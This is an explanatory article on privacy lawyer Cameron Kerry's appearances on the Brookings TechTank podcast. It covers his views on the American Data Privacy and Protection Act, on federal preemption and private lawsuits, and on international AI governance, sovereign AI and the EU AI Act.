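# Cameron Kerry on the Brookings TechTank podcast: privacy law, the EU AI Act and international AI cooperation

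## Who Cameron Kerry is and what the podcast record contains

Cameron F. Kerry is an American lawyer and former government official who works on privacy law and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. Brookings also produces TechTank, a podcast on technology policy. Kerry has been a guest on at least two episodes, one in June 2022 about a federal privacy bill and one in February 2026 about an international AI summit in India. The 2026 episode has a full transcript. The 2022 episode's web page has a short description and links to the audio, and is a much weaker basis for statements about his views.

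### From the Commerce Department to Brookings

Kerry told the magazine Legal Business in the interview *In conversation* that his best college paper compared French and American rights to privacy, though data protection remained abstract to him until he practised law. He earned his law degree from Boston College in 1978, worked at the firm Mintz Levin and taught telecommunications law at Suffolk University before joining the Obama administration in 2009.

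Kerry was general counsel, or chief lawyer, of the US Department of Commerce and for a time its acting secretary. As acting secretary, he was in charge of 43,000 employees, according to his Brookings staff profile, *Cameron F. Kerry*. His brother John was secretary of state at the time.

The government work most relevant to the podcast is a 2012 White House paper, *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World*, which set out a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. Kerry led its development, according to his Brookings profile and a speaker biography, Aspen Ideas' *Cam Kerry*. He then drafted legislation to put it into effect and discussed it with the European Union and other foreign partners. Congress never enacted that legislation, and the United States still had no comprehensive privacy law when Kerry discussed the problem on TechTank in June 2022.

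Kerry joined Brookings in December 2013 as its first Ann R. and Andrew H. Tisch Distinguished Visiting Fellow, a post for people from government, business, journalism and academia. He has also been senior counsel at the law firm Sidley Austin and a visiting scholar at the MIT Media Lab. Aspen Ideas also lists him as a member of a Microsoft advisory board, which is relevant when he discusses rules that would bind Microsoft.

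Kerry leads two projects at Brookings. The Privacy Debate brings policymakers and interested parties together to discuss a national privacy law. The Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI) is a dialogue between outside experts and officials from seven governments, those of the United States, Canada, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Australia. Brookings has run it since 2019 with the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels. High-level officials meet people from industry, universities and civil society at round tables, and the organisers turn the discussions into reports. Kerry leads the forum with Elham Tabassi of Brookings and Andrea Renda of the Brussels centre.

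The forum makes recommendations but has no power to make rules. By Brookings' count, it held nine dialogues in its first 18 months. In October 2021 it published an interim report, which Kerry wrote with three others, making 15 recommendations on regulation, technical standards and joint research. Neither India nor China belongs to the forum, which matters a little for the 2026 episode because Kerry discusses a summit whose host is not a member of the forum he helps to lead.

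### The podcast and the blog of the same name

TechTank began on 6 August 2020. Turner Lee and West (2020), in *Introducing TechTank*, announced it as a joint venture with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, and promised a mix of round tables and one-on-one interviews. The regular hosts are Brookings scholars Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West, though colleagues sometimes stand in. Turner Lee directs the Brookings Center for Technology Innovation, where Kerry is a fellow. Episodes run about half an hour and come out roughly every two weeks. The *TechTank* entry in the podcast directory Pod Engine showed 140 episodes by late July 2026.

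Brookings also has a blog called TechTank, which is easy to confuse with the podcast because its front page shows written posts and podcast episodes side by side. In autumn 2026, the page listed a 16 October article by Kerry and four co-authors, "How are countries evaluating AI models?", in the same column as a 5 October podcast episode on AI agents that did not feature him. A reference to "Kerry in TechTank" may therefore mean something he wrote.

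### The two episodes with Kerry

| | June 2022 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Will Americans finally see bipartisan federal privacy legislation? | What to expect from the India AI Impact Summit |
| Date | 27 June 2022 | 16 February 2026 (the transcript page has 17 February) |
| Host | Nicol Turner Lee | Brooke Tanner, guest host |
| Other guest | Jennifer King, Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI | Elham Tabassi, Brookings |
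| Subject | Draft of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act | AI summit in New Delhi, 16–20 February |
| Transcript | None on the episode's pages | Full |

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) was a bipartisan federal privacy bill of 2022 that did not become law. Three terms from the debate over it come up often in Kerry's work. Federal preemption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. A private right of action lets individuals, not only public authorities, sue over a breach of a law. Data minimisation means that a company may collect and use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose.

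The 2026 conversation uses different terms. Kerry and his colleagues use "interoperability" to mean that different countries' AI rules, standards and systems can work together without being identical. Sovereign AI is a country's effort to control key parts of AI itself, such as chips, data centres and models. Kerry also mentions the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary scheme of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. Under it, AI developers report how they follow a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023.

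The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, sets duties according to how risky a use or model is. It is central to much of the international debate on AI rules, but nobody names it in the 2026 transcript. Kerry mentions the European Union twice, once as a government interested in sovereign AI and once as a trading partner of India.

### What a transcript can support, and what a description can

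Readers can check Kerry's words in the February 2026 episode directly, because Brookings' *What to expect from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) includes a transcript, in which he gives eight substantive answers. The text looks like lightly corrected speech recognition, and at least one error reverses his meaning. The transcript has Kerry saying that India continues to "trade insignificant degrees with China and with Russia". He almost certainly said "in significant degrees", because he has just said that India goes its own way and has signed trade agreements with Washington and Brussels, and the sentence uses "but" to mark a contrast. Anyone quoting him should read the surrounding lines or, better, listen to the recording.

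Tabassi's statements are also not Kerry's. She speaks at greater length than he does and gives more detail on standards and on who should be responsible for harm. Near the end, Kerry says that she has "really given the answers" on what the summit should achieve, but that endorsement is too general to attribute each of her points to him.

The setting was friendly. Tanner, Tabassi and Kerry had just co-written a paper on AI sovereignty, which Tanner expected Brookings to publish that weekend. She asked Kerry to expand on his views and seldom pressed him to defend them. She also wished both guests safe travels to New Delhi, so their comments about the summit there are expectations from before it took place.

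The evidence for the June 2022 episode is a three-paragraph description. The same text appears on the podcast's own page, Brookings' *Will Americans finally see bipartisan federal privacy legislation?*, and on Lawfare's site under the host's name, as Turner Lee (2022), in *Will Americans Finally See Bipartisan Federal Privacy Legislation?*, so the two pages count as one piece of evidence. The description lists the participants and gives the plan, which was to go through the draft bill, discuss what Congress was still negotiating and consider what the bill would mean for Americans' privacy.

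The description includes the opinion that a federal privacy framework is "way overdue". Kerry may well agree, given his career, but the sentence is from the podcast's introduction and is not a quotation from him. Turner Lee also lists preemption and the right to sue among the bill's features, without indicating what Kerry or King thought of either. Kerry's position on the ADPPA has to be taken from what he wrote about it.

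### Whether there are other episodes

No third TechTank episode with Kerry turned up in the published episode lists, nor did any episode on the EU AI Act with him as a guest. This is weaker evidence for the podcast's early years, because the lists are patchy for that period but good for recent years.

The record is thinnest for the podcast's first two years. The podcast released ten episodes in 2020, but Brookings' *The TechTank Podcast looks back at important stories from 2020* (2020) gives details of only three. For March to November 2021, the directory PodM8 copied twenty dated titles from Brookings, but the list names no guests. The episode from 15 November 2021 is about whether the country does enough to protect consumer choice and privacy. Kerry would have been an obvious guest, but the list doesn't show whether Turner Lee or West invited him.

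Brookings' *Celebrating two years of tech policy with the TechTank Podcast* (2022) picked out five episodes from the previous twelve months. It left out Kerry's confirmed appearance that summer, on the privacy episode, so his absence from the list is no evidence that he made no others.

Coverage is much better from November 2022 on. The directory Live Radious reproduces descriptions of episodes of Brookings' *TechTank* from then until about June 2026. Most name the guests, and Kerry's name appears only in the description of the India episode. A few descriptions are cut off before the guests' names, including one about AI rules for virtual worlds and one from 2026 about privacy in connected cars.

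The available listings don't name Kerry as a guest on any *TechTank* episode after the one on the India summit, though the guests on two later episodes are unknown. Brookings numbers the India episode 37 in the fifth season on Acast, which hosts the podcast's audio. Acast's latest listing, as of 5 December 2026, runs from episode 44 of that season to the second episode of the sixth, and it names guests other than Kerry for every episode. The two directories show six episodes between 37 and 44, as the numbering implies. Four of them have named guests, and Kerry is not among them. The descriptions of the other two, on connected cars and on teenagers' use of AI, are cut off before any guest is named.

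The Brookings episode closest to European AI law is *On European digital sovereignty and platform regulation with Marietje Schaake*, from October 2025. Guest host Courtney Radsch talks to Schaake, a Stanford fellow, about Europe's attempts to reassert control over technology companies. They discuss the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which govern online platforms, and Kerry does not take part. Kerry could have discussed the AI Act with one of the hosts earlier, since the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021 and the guest lists for that year are missing. It seems unlikely that he discussed it at length on the podcast after 2022.

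### Interviews on other podcasts

Kerry has discussed privacy law on several other programmes, and his remarks there could easily be misattributed to TechTank. The Lawfare Podcast is the most likely to be confused with it, because Lawfare helped to launch TechTank. Kerry appeared on a Lawfare Podcast panel, published as *What Should Privacy Legislation Do?* (Patja, Wittes and colleagues, 2019), on 14 September 2019, almost a year before TechTank existed. He also presented a framework for privacy legislation on a different Brookings podcast, in the episode *America's data privacy problem*.

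In 2020 Angelique Carson interviewed Kerry for The Privacy Advisor Podcast, a programme of the International Association of Privacy Professionals. According to the description in *How can we overcome gridlock on a U.S. privacy bill?*, they discussed one of his reports, on how to break the deadlock over preemption and the private right of action.

The most useful of these interviews for the ADPPA is *The Data Diva E103*, an episode of "The Data Diva" Talks Privacy Podcast in which the privacy consultant Debbie Reynolds interviews Kerry about the bill and international data transfers. Its transcript is good evidence of what Kerry told Reynolds. It cannot fill the gap in the June 2022 episode, because there he was responding to a different host and a second guest.

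## Federal privacy legislation: the June 2022 episode and his reports

TechTank released its episode about the ADPPA on 27 June 2022. Three of the four lawmakers who led the responsible committees had published a discussion draft of the bill on 3 June. They were Frank Pallone, a Democrat, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, in the House, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, in the Senate. The fourth, the Democrat Maria Cantwell, chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and criticised the draft from the start.

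Without a transcript of the episode, the closest record of Kerry's views at the time is *Endgame On* (2022), an article he published with Brookings a few days earlier. Nicol Turner Lee, who hosted the episode, already supported the compromise he proposed, having co-written his main report on federal privacy legislation two years before.

### What the draft contained

According to the Brookings description, the draft called for data minimisation, limits on targeted advertising, data portability, stronger protection for children and measures against algorithmic discrimination. It also would have preempted state laws and given people a limited right to sue.

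The draft centred on data minimisation. Companies could process personal data only where this was reasonable, proportionate and limited, and the draft listed accepted uses such as filling orders and keeping systems secure. People could opt out of targeted advertising and move their data from one service to another. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) describes the version that a House committee approved that July. That version barred companies from using personal data to discriminate by race, gender or other protected characteristics, and from targeting advertising at anyone they knew to be under 17. Companies holding the most data also had to assess the effects of their algorithms.

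Kerry thought the draft got the most important thing right by limiting data collection and use. He wrote in June that these limits would protect people "regardless of what boxes they check". Later that year, on The Data Diva Talks Privacy Podcast, he called it the first bill that would really affect how companies handle data. He wanted it to go further on advertising, with federal rules to separate good targeting from bad. He said an advert that exposes someone's sexuality does harm, while one that offers cosmetics for dark skin is probably benign.

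### Why Kerry gave up on consent

In *Why protecting privacy is a losing game today*, Kerry (2018) explains why those limits mattered so much to him. US law relied heavily on "notice and consent", under which a company could do what its privacy policy allowed once the user had ticked a box. Regulators mostly stepped in when a company broke its own promises. Kerry wrote that informed consent may have been practical two decades earlier but had become "a fantasy".

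People don't read privacy policies, and he doubted that better drafting would help much, because a short policy leaves out too much and a complete one is too complicated. Even a careful reader cannot know what a company might infer by combining data from several sources. A lot of data is also collected without any opportunity for consent. For example, shops use beacons to pick up phone identifiers, and a smart speaker may pick up what a house guest says. Companies also set the limits on their own conduct, because they write the policies.

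Kerry wanted rules that would apply regardless of what users had agreed to. Companies would have to use data in ways that fit the context in which people provided it, an idea from the 2012 White House paper. He added a "golden rule" that companies should put the interests of the people the data is about ahead of their own. He thought the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation was too prescriptive for the United States to copy.

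The essay is more convincing about the failure of consent than about the golden rule, which gives a company little idea of what it may do with location data, for example. By 2022, Kerry was less enthusiastic about the idea. Cantwell wanted the ADPPA to include a similar "duty of loyalty", and Kerry wrote that it was unclear how much this would add to a bill that directly limited collection and use.

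### The 2020 report: which state laws would survive

By 2020 Wicker and Cantwell had rival privacy bills that agreed on much but were far apart on preemption and private lawsuits. Wicker's would have overridden nearly all state privacy law and given individuals no right to sue. Cantwell's would have left stricter state laws in place and allowed lawsuits with almost no limits. In *Bridging the Gaps*, Kerry, Morris and colleagues (2020) proposed a trade in which business would get a largely uniform national law and privacy advocates would get a limited right for individuals to sue.

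Under the report's proposal, federal law would override any state law on the collection, processing, sharing or security of personal data that was inconsistent with it, even if the state law was stricter. The report takes the word "inconsistent" from a 1984 law on cable television. In the writers' experience, the parties had settled most disputes under that law by accommodation. Because the word doesn't specify exactly which state laws would be overridden, the writers also wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that would enforce the law, to rule on particular conflicts. The FTC could override only as much of a state law as necessary.

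A lot of state law would survive:

- general consumer protection law and civil rights law
- contract, property and tort law
- laws on data breach notification
- laws on the privacy of employees, students and library users
- laws on public records, social security numbers and vehicle licences
- state constitutions

State officials could also enforce the federal law. State laws that let individuals sue over privacy would lose the protection that Cantwell's bill offered.

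After eight years the override would partly lapse. A state could then pass a stricter law if it explicitly stated that the law supplemented the federal one. Kerry and his co-authors copied this from 1996 amendments to the Fair Credit Reporting Act. They expected business to lobby against the expiry date and advocates to defend it, and they thought the argument would make Congress check whether its law was working.

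### The 2020 report: who could sue, and for what

Any individual directly and substantially affected by a violation could sue, but what they had to prove depended on which duty the company had broken.

| What the company did | What the person would have to prove |
|---|---|
| Caused financial, physical or reputational injury, a highly offensive intrusion on privacy, or unlawful discrimination | The harm was reasonably foreseeable, even if the company was unaware of any violation |
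| Broke the main privacy rules, such as those on consent, data security or limits on use | The company acted knowingly or with reckless disregard for people's privacy or security |
| Broke administrative rules, such as those on access requests, risk assessments or privacy officers | The violation was wilful or repeated |

Most successful claimants would recover only their actual losses and legal costs. For wilful or repeated violations a court could award up to $1,000 a day, but a one-time event would not count as repeated just because it affected many people. That clause was included because fixed damages multiply in class actions. Kerry and colleagues cite a $925 million award against the marketing company ViSalus under a law on automated calls.

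Before suing, a person would have to complain to the company and give it time to put things right, typically 30 to 45 days. Cases such as stalking, where waiting could be dangerous, would be exempt. The company could offer money at this stage, and a claimant who rejected the offer and later won less might have to pay litigation costs. Class actions would face extra hurdles adapted from securities law, and nobody could sue for about two years, while the FTC finished writing its rules.

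### One sale of location data under both plans

Suppose a weather app records where a woman in California goes and, without her consent, sells the record to a data broker, a company that gathers and resells personal data. According to Kerry, California's law lets her opt out of such sales but allows her to sue only over certain data breaches, so she could not sue over this sale.

Under the 2020 proposal, the app would have needed her express consent because precise location counts as sensitive data. Kerry and his co-authors exempted apps that use a location briefly, for instance to find the nearest coffee shop, and then discard it, but this app kept the data and sold it. The federal consent rule would replace California's opt-out.

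If the sale led a stalker to her door, she could sue immediately and would need to show only that the app should have foreseen the harm. If nothing further happened to her, she would first have to complain to the company and then prove that it had acted knowingly or recklessly. That may not be hard if the sale was deliberate. Proving a loss would be harder, since it is difficult to put a dollar value on a broker having a record of her movements. The award of up to $1,000 a day would therefore matter a great deal, but she could get it only if the violation was wilful or repeated.

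The ADPPA would also have required her consent. On a podcast published by Tech Policy Press, Hendrix (2022), in *The Sunday Show*, interviewed Nora Benavidez of the advocacy group Free Press, who listed precise location among the bill's sensitive data. But the June draft made it much harder for the woman to reach a court:

- She could not sue until the law had been in effect for four years.
- She would then have to notify the FTC and her state's attorney general and wait 60 days while they decided whether to bring the case themselves. Any demand she made to the company before then would be unlawful.
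- If her demand letter left out wording that the bill prescribed, she would forfeit her claim.
- If the app's terms required arbitration, an adult would have to go to a private arbitrator. Only under-18s were exempt.

She also could not sue for a breach of the data minimisation rule, so her case would probably have to rest on the missing consent. Kerry called the rule's omission from the right to sue egregious, because it left people unable to sue over unexpected and undisclosed uses of their data. He accepted that the bill needed some delay before lawsuits began, but he considered the rules on notices and letters traps. The July committee version cut the delay to two years and softened the rule on letters.

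If California had decided to ban all sales of location data, it would have had to wait eight years under the 2020 proposal. The ADPPA would have blocked the ban indefinitely.

### The case against preemption

California officials objected to this. Ashkan Soltani, then executive director of the state's privacy agency, told The Markup in July 2022 that the bill would lock protections "into amber" while technology moved on. He called preemption "a false choice", because laws such as the Clean Air Act set a federal minimum and let states go further. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also opposed the freeze, and ten state attorneys general asked Congress for "a floor, not a ceiling". Californians for Consumer Privacy, which campaigned against preemption of the state's law, pointed out that the state agency would lose its right to audit businesses. It also warned that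 a future FTC could override more state law simply by issuing a regulation.

Kerry's main reply, both to Julia Angwin of The Markup and on the Data Diva podcast, was that Californians would be better off under the ADPPA. He said California's law still lets a company set its own limits through its privacy policy, while the federal bill ties collection to specific uses, would also cover small businesses, and would allow lawsuits over much more than data breaches. Soltani disagreed, saying California's law was stronger on data minimisation, among other things.

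Some national advocates agreed with Kerry on this. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports told Hendrix that the committee's version restricted companies' secondary uses of data more than any state law he had seen, and Benavidez also thought the federal bill was stronger than California's law. But Brookman thought it was fair to worry about freezing the law, because Congress seldom acts and states move faster.

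Kerry's answer on that point was political. He told Angwin that preemption was "part of the price of getting strong protections". The 2020 report makes the related argument that going state by state is slow and uneven, since it took more than 15 years for all 50 states to adopt laws as basic as data breach notification. Neither argument addresses Soltani's question of what happens when the federal law falls behind. Kerry's own eight-year expiry date would have addressed it at least partly, but the ADPPA had no such date and he does not mention the idea in the published interview.

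### The case against private lawsuits

Business groups complained that the bill preempted too little state law and let people sue too easily. Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that it would create "a new national privacy patchwork", with special treatment for California and room for lawyers to keep suing under state consumer law. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, also objected in its *American Data Privacy and Protection Act Review* (2022) to the long list of state laws that the June draft left in force, including the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which covers data such as fingerprints and face scans.

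Kerry partly agreed about Illinois, saying on the Data Diva podcast that he would probably have preempted its biometric law. But he would not accept full preemption, because it would wipe out a century of state privacy law.

The companies that Kerry and his co-authors consulted for the 2020 report were concerned about nuisance suits and about class actions in which the sums at stake push a company to settle regardless of the merits, but they did not oppose all litigation. Kerry responded with the set of filters and argued that public agencies could not handle enforcement alone. He and his co-authors wanted at least 500 more FTC staff for privacy. Even then, the agency would have had a small staff for the US population compared with the British regulator, which had over 500 employees for a country with a fifth as many people.

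The filters address much of what businesses objected to. They would also discourage people with real but small losses, who would have to go through the complaint procedure and prove a state of mind to recover very little. Kerry seems to have accepted this as necessary to get any right to sue. He told Angwin that the Obama administration had discussed including one in its own proposal but dropped the idea because the proposal would have lost what business support it had.

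### What became of the ADPPA and its successors

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the ADPPA 53 to 2 on 20 July 2022, the first time a congressional committee had sent a comprehensive privacy bill to the floor. In August, Kerry published *Federal privacy negotiators should accept victory gracefully* (2022) with Brookings, mostly as an appeal to Cantwell. He went through her objections and argued that the remaining gaps were small. For instance, the committee had already exempted claims over gender-based or partner violence from mandatory arbitration.

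It did not work. Tech Policy Press' *Make Privacy Legislation a Lame Duck Priority* attributed the delay to Cantwell's concerns about enforcement and to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and other Californians' concerns about their state's law. The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress without a vote in the full House.

In *Is there hope for privacy legislation in this Congress?* (27 March 2024), Kerry wrote that he saw no vehicle for a comprehensive privacy law, though he allowed that this Congress could surprise. Eleven days later, Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers made the next attempt, releasing a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act that incorporated parts of the ADPPA (Congressional Research Service, *The American Privacy Rights Act*, 2024). Cantwell was now a sponsor, but the old disputes over preemption and private lawsuits returned, and this bill did not become law either.

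House Republicans then wrote their own bill, the SECURE Data Act, which John Joyce introduced on 22 April 2026. It came out of a working group that the committee's chairman had set up in February 2025, according to Zweifel-Keegan and Botero's *SECURE Data Act* (2026). The bill would replace 22 state laws, the news agency IANS reported in *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026). The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it, and individuals could not sue, as the law firm K&L Gates explains in *Is America Finally Getting a National Data Privacy Law?* (2026).

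The day after Joyce introduced the bill, Kerry (2026) wrote in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* that it departed significantly from the earlier bipartisan attempts and deepened the divides on key issues, which would make the necessary agreement between the parties hard to reach. This fits his earlier position, since he had for years defended broad preemption in exchange for giving individuals the right to sue. The bill gives business the preemption but does not include that right.

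Congress still had no national privacy law on 3 June, when a House subcommittee held a hearing on the bill and Whittaker (2026) assessed it in *New Data Privacy Legislation is a Good Start*. The House has also been working on narrower bills about children. Later in June, House leaders announced a bipartisan agreement on children's internet safety that included provisions on privacy and data brokers (Roll Call, *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill*, 2026). On 1 September, a subcommittee advanced a Republican bill after replacing a proposed social media ban for children with a rule on consent to data use (Roll Call, *Panel punts kids' social media ban for data consent mandate*, 2026).

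## Compatible rules across borders: the EU AI Act, interoperability and sovereign AI

In the February 2026 episode, Brooke Tanner asked Kerry whether India's approach to AI would help different countries' rules work together. "I certainly hope so," he replied, according to the Brookings transcript. But he pointed out that many governments, including India's and the European Union, want more of the "AI stack" inside their own borders. The stack is everything an AI system depends on, from minerals and chips to data, models and applications. Kerry saw a tension between that goal and interoperability, with "some risk of fragmentation", but he could support sovereign AI if countries pursued it in interoperable and adaptive ways.

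He then compared the development and regulation of AI to the global internet, which runs on interoperable protocols and networks, and said AI will bring more benefits if it can operate the same way. In his answer of about a minute and a half, Kerry doesn't explain how a law could resemble a network protocol, but he and three colleagues from the Forum for Cooperation on AI had explained it in a report published a year earlier.

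### Many forums and no central regulator

By early 2025, governments and international bodies had produced ethics principles, codes of conduct, safety institutes, a European law and a treaty. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argued that the disorder among these efforts was mostly useful and that a central system under a single body, which some people wanted, would be premature.

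They describe their alternative as distributed, networked and iterative. "Distributed" means separate bodies do separate jobs and none is in charge of the rest. "Networked" means their memberships overlap and they build on each other's work. "Iterative" means they keep revising what they do as the technology changes, and some efforts will fail. For example, Japan proposed a study of AI to the G7 in 2016. The G7 passed the work to the OECD, which adopted ethics principles in 2019. Those principles spread to 44 countries and became a basis for a G20 declaration.

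| Body | Main job in the network |
|---|---|
| G7 | Starts initiatives among a few rich, fairly like-minded countries |
| OECD, with the Global Partnership on AI | Develops principles and reporting schemes, and brings in more countries |
| AI safety institutes | Research risks and test models |
| Standards bodies such as ISO and IEC | Write technical standards that companies can use under different legal systems |
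| United Nations | Gives all countries a voice, organises scientific assessments and helps poorer countries gain access to AI |
| National governments and the EU | Make and enforce binding law |

Speed was one reason for preferring this arrangement. In 2023 the G7's Hiroshima process, developers' voluntary commitments to the White House and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety all came within about six months. Another reason was that different problems need different groups of countries. Kerry and his co-authors thought that limits on military AI had to start with the United States and China, while allies could cooperate more deeply on most other rules.

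They also cite Metcalfe's law, which relates the power of a network to the square of its connection points. Eight connected forums have 28 possible pairs, and sixteen have 120. More pairs give officials more ways to pass on news of a risk, but also more meetings to attend. The extra meetings are hardest on the small and poor countries that Kerry and his co-authors want to bring in.

The internet analogy works best for resilience. Data can take another route when a cable fails, and the G7 can still reach agreement when talks at the UN stall. The analogy is less convincing on compatibility, which Tanner had asked about. Networks can exchange data because they all use the same protocols, but countries have no common protocol for AI law, so two forums can easily produce incompatible rules. Kerry and colleagues rely mainly on technical standards to prevent this. The joint ISO and IEC committee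 on AI had members from 59 countries and had published 21 standards by early 2025.

Kerry and his co-authors' main example of successful self-government is ICANN, the organisation that manages internet names and numbers. Kerry took part in its move away from US government oversight, first as an official and later as a lawyer at the firm advising on the new structure. ICANN shows that companies, engineers and civil society can run something important without a treaty. But it manages one system of names for the whole internet, so it also suggests that a network needs some central coordination. Kerry and his co-authors concede that AI raises much broader policy questions and needs more involvement from governments. They also concede that the internet spread harmful information and that engineers had to add security and privacy later.

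### The case for a central institution

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever have called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to regulate the most advanced AI. The argument for such a body is that voluntary codes cannot stop a developer that ignores them, and that companies can move to wherever the rules are weakest. Kerry and his co-authors share the second concern, warning that differences between national rules could set off a race to the bottom.

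They reply that AI is a poor match for the nuclear model. Nuclear energy was never a broad general-purpose technology, whereas the same AI that helps discover drugs can help someone develop a biological weapon. They also doubt that any one body could keep up, and they expect a large one to get stuck in bureaucracy and rivalry between states. UN members had recently shown little interest in central control. The General Assembly had declined to back an AI fund run by the UN Secretariat and avoided a proposal for a new UN body to coordinate standards.

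This is a good argument against putting one agency in charge of all AI. It is weaker against a narrow inspectorate for the most powerful models, because inspectors could visit a few large developers without regulating every hospital or bank that uses their products. According to the report, only a few countries and companies could build such models at the end of 2024, which would have made inspection easier.

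The forum had been weighing a network against a new institution since at least May 2024, the date Brookings lists for a dialogue on the question. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a Brookings briefing for the forum's July 2026 dialogue, reports a new call for a global system from the UN Secretary-General. The UN had just convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the first session of its dialogue on AI governance, within weeks of a G7 meeting with AI executives in France. So far, the UN's larger role has added another forum to the network without replacing it.

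### What the sovereignty paper adds

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues published *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, the paper Tanner mentioned on the podcast, on 17 February 2026. It defines AI sovereignty as a range of strategies for making independent decisions about AI, which need not mean self-sufficiency.

The paper's main finding is that almost no country can control the full stack, because a few countries and companies dominate its most important parts. Even the leaders have gaps. The paper ranks the United States as a leader in every layer except physical inputs, such as minerals and energy, and EU members as leaders in every layer except computing hardware.

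The paper recommends "managed interdependence". A government would work out which foreign suppliers it depends on at each layer, decide which of these dependencies it can realistically reduce, and spread the rest across several suppliers and partners. It would also use standards and purchasing rules to keep systems compatible. For instance, a government that relied on one foreign cloud company might add a second and require that data can move between them, which would be much cheaper than building a national cloud.

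Tanner and colleagues are more sympathetic than Kerry is on the podcast to countries' reasons for wanting sovereign AI, but more sceptical that they can fully achieve it. Kerry goes almost straight from the wish for domestic AI to the risk of fragmentation. The paper calls the aims "often legitimate" and discusses them at length, including military security, jobs and models that work in local languages. Singapore, for example, developed its SEA-LION models partly to avoid a "West Coast American bias". The paper's central claim is that full sovereignty is out of reach, which Kerry never says on the podcast. In both, his condition is that national systems remain interoperable.

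The paper also distinguishes industrial policy from protectionism by whether a measure mainly builds domestic capacity while leaving the market open, or discriminates against foreign companies to favour national champions. A subsidy for training engineers would clearly count as industrial policy. A rule requiring public bodies to buy a domestic model would probably count as protectionism, though its supporters could argue that no domestic model will survive without those customers.

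Kerry was more sceptical of sovereignty five years earlier. *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2021) accepted some national industrial policy but treated digital sovereignty mostly as a source of trade barriers, and described China as the main threat to a common digital world. The 2026 paper treats the United States as part of the problem, because its export controls, tariffs and threats over Greenland have made allies doubt that they can rely on American technology. President Trump also ordered the government out of 66 international organisations in early 2026, which, according to the paper, is likely to give other countries more reason to build their own systems. Only Kerry and Andrea Renda are credited on both papers, so the change may not be entirely Kerry's.

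### The case for national control

Tabassi gave the argument for national control more fully than Kerry did on the podcast. When a few countries or companies hold the most advanced AI, she said, most others become dependent on their technology and may have to accept their rules. Systems designed elsewhere can also work badly, and she mentioned medical AI trained on other populations and the many dialects of India. The paper adds that access could be cut off suddenly, and that a government may be uneasy about analysing military data on a foreign company's cloud.

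Kerry did not answer this directly in the episode, though he later attributed the concentration of AI to talent as well as wealth. His written answer is managed interdependence. Its obvious weakness is that a country can spread its risk only if there is a second supplier, and for some layers, such as the most advanced chips, there may be no good one. The country then has to trust its allies, and the paper itself explains why that trust has declined.

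The US government has tried to make use of the demand for sovereignty by offering to help countries build "sovereign AI" with American technology, according to Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026). Those countries can configure the systems and set the rules for their use, but the chips, leading models and cloud services remain American or under American control. This arrangement would do little for a government that mainly fears a US export ban.

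Brookings has a possible conflict of interest, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC are among its donors and sell much of what sovereign AI is meant to replace. The paper includes a statement that no donation influenced its conclusions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also found self-sufficiency impossible for most countries and proposed thinking of sovereignty as agency, the ability to make real choices while depending on others.

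### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The European Union has gone furthest in writing binding rules. Kerry does not discuss the AI Act in the 2026 transcript, so this section relies on his reports for his views on it.

The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, which include many in medicine, education and hiring, are subject to detailed requirements. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, the main requirement is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Minimal-risk systems face no new requirements. Separate rules, added after the original proposal of April 2021, cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

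The Act became law in August 2024 and its duties start in stages:

- The bans have applied since 2 February 2025.
- The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.
- The original date for most high-risk duties was 2 August 2026.
- High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, originally had until 2 August 2027.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI to no later than December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states, so companies should check the dates in the current text of the law.

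### What Kerry supported and what worried him

In 2021, Kerry and colleagues supported the Act's basic design because it concentrated on risky uses and left most AI alone. They saw its four risk levels as a useful model for discussion between countries. They also wanted a broad definition of AI that did not depend on a particular technique, because a narrow one would quickly become outdated and be easier to get around. A month later, the EU Council's presidency proposed limiting the definition to machine learning, according to *The European Union AI Act*, a policy brief for the forum (Meltzer and Tielemans, 2022).

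Kerry's main worry was that countries would agree on principles and then write incompatible rules. Developers might have to build a different version of a system for each market, which large companies can afford much more easily than small ones. The 2021 report cites an OECD estimate that differences in regulation cost the financial industry about $780 billion a year. This shows that such costs can be large, but it is weak evidence of what they would be for AI. The report also calls parts of the Act vague. For instance, many consumer products influence behaviour to some degree, and the proposed ban on manipulative AI did not make clear which of them it would cover.

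Kerry and his co-authors asked all seven governments in the forum, including the EU and the United States, to consult each other before adopting AI rules and to agree on a definition of AI, a way of classifying risks and a short list of banned uses. Regulators in health, transport and finance would cooperate first because they already had experience with high-risk products. The report urged governments to move quickly, since laws are easier to align before they are final.

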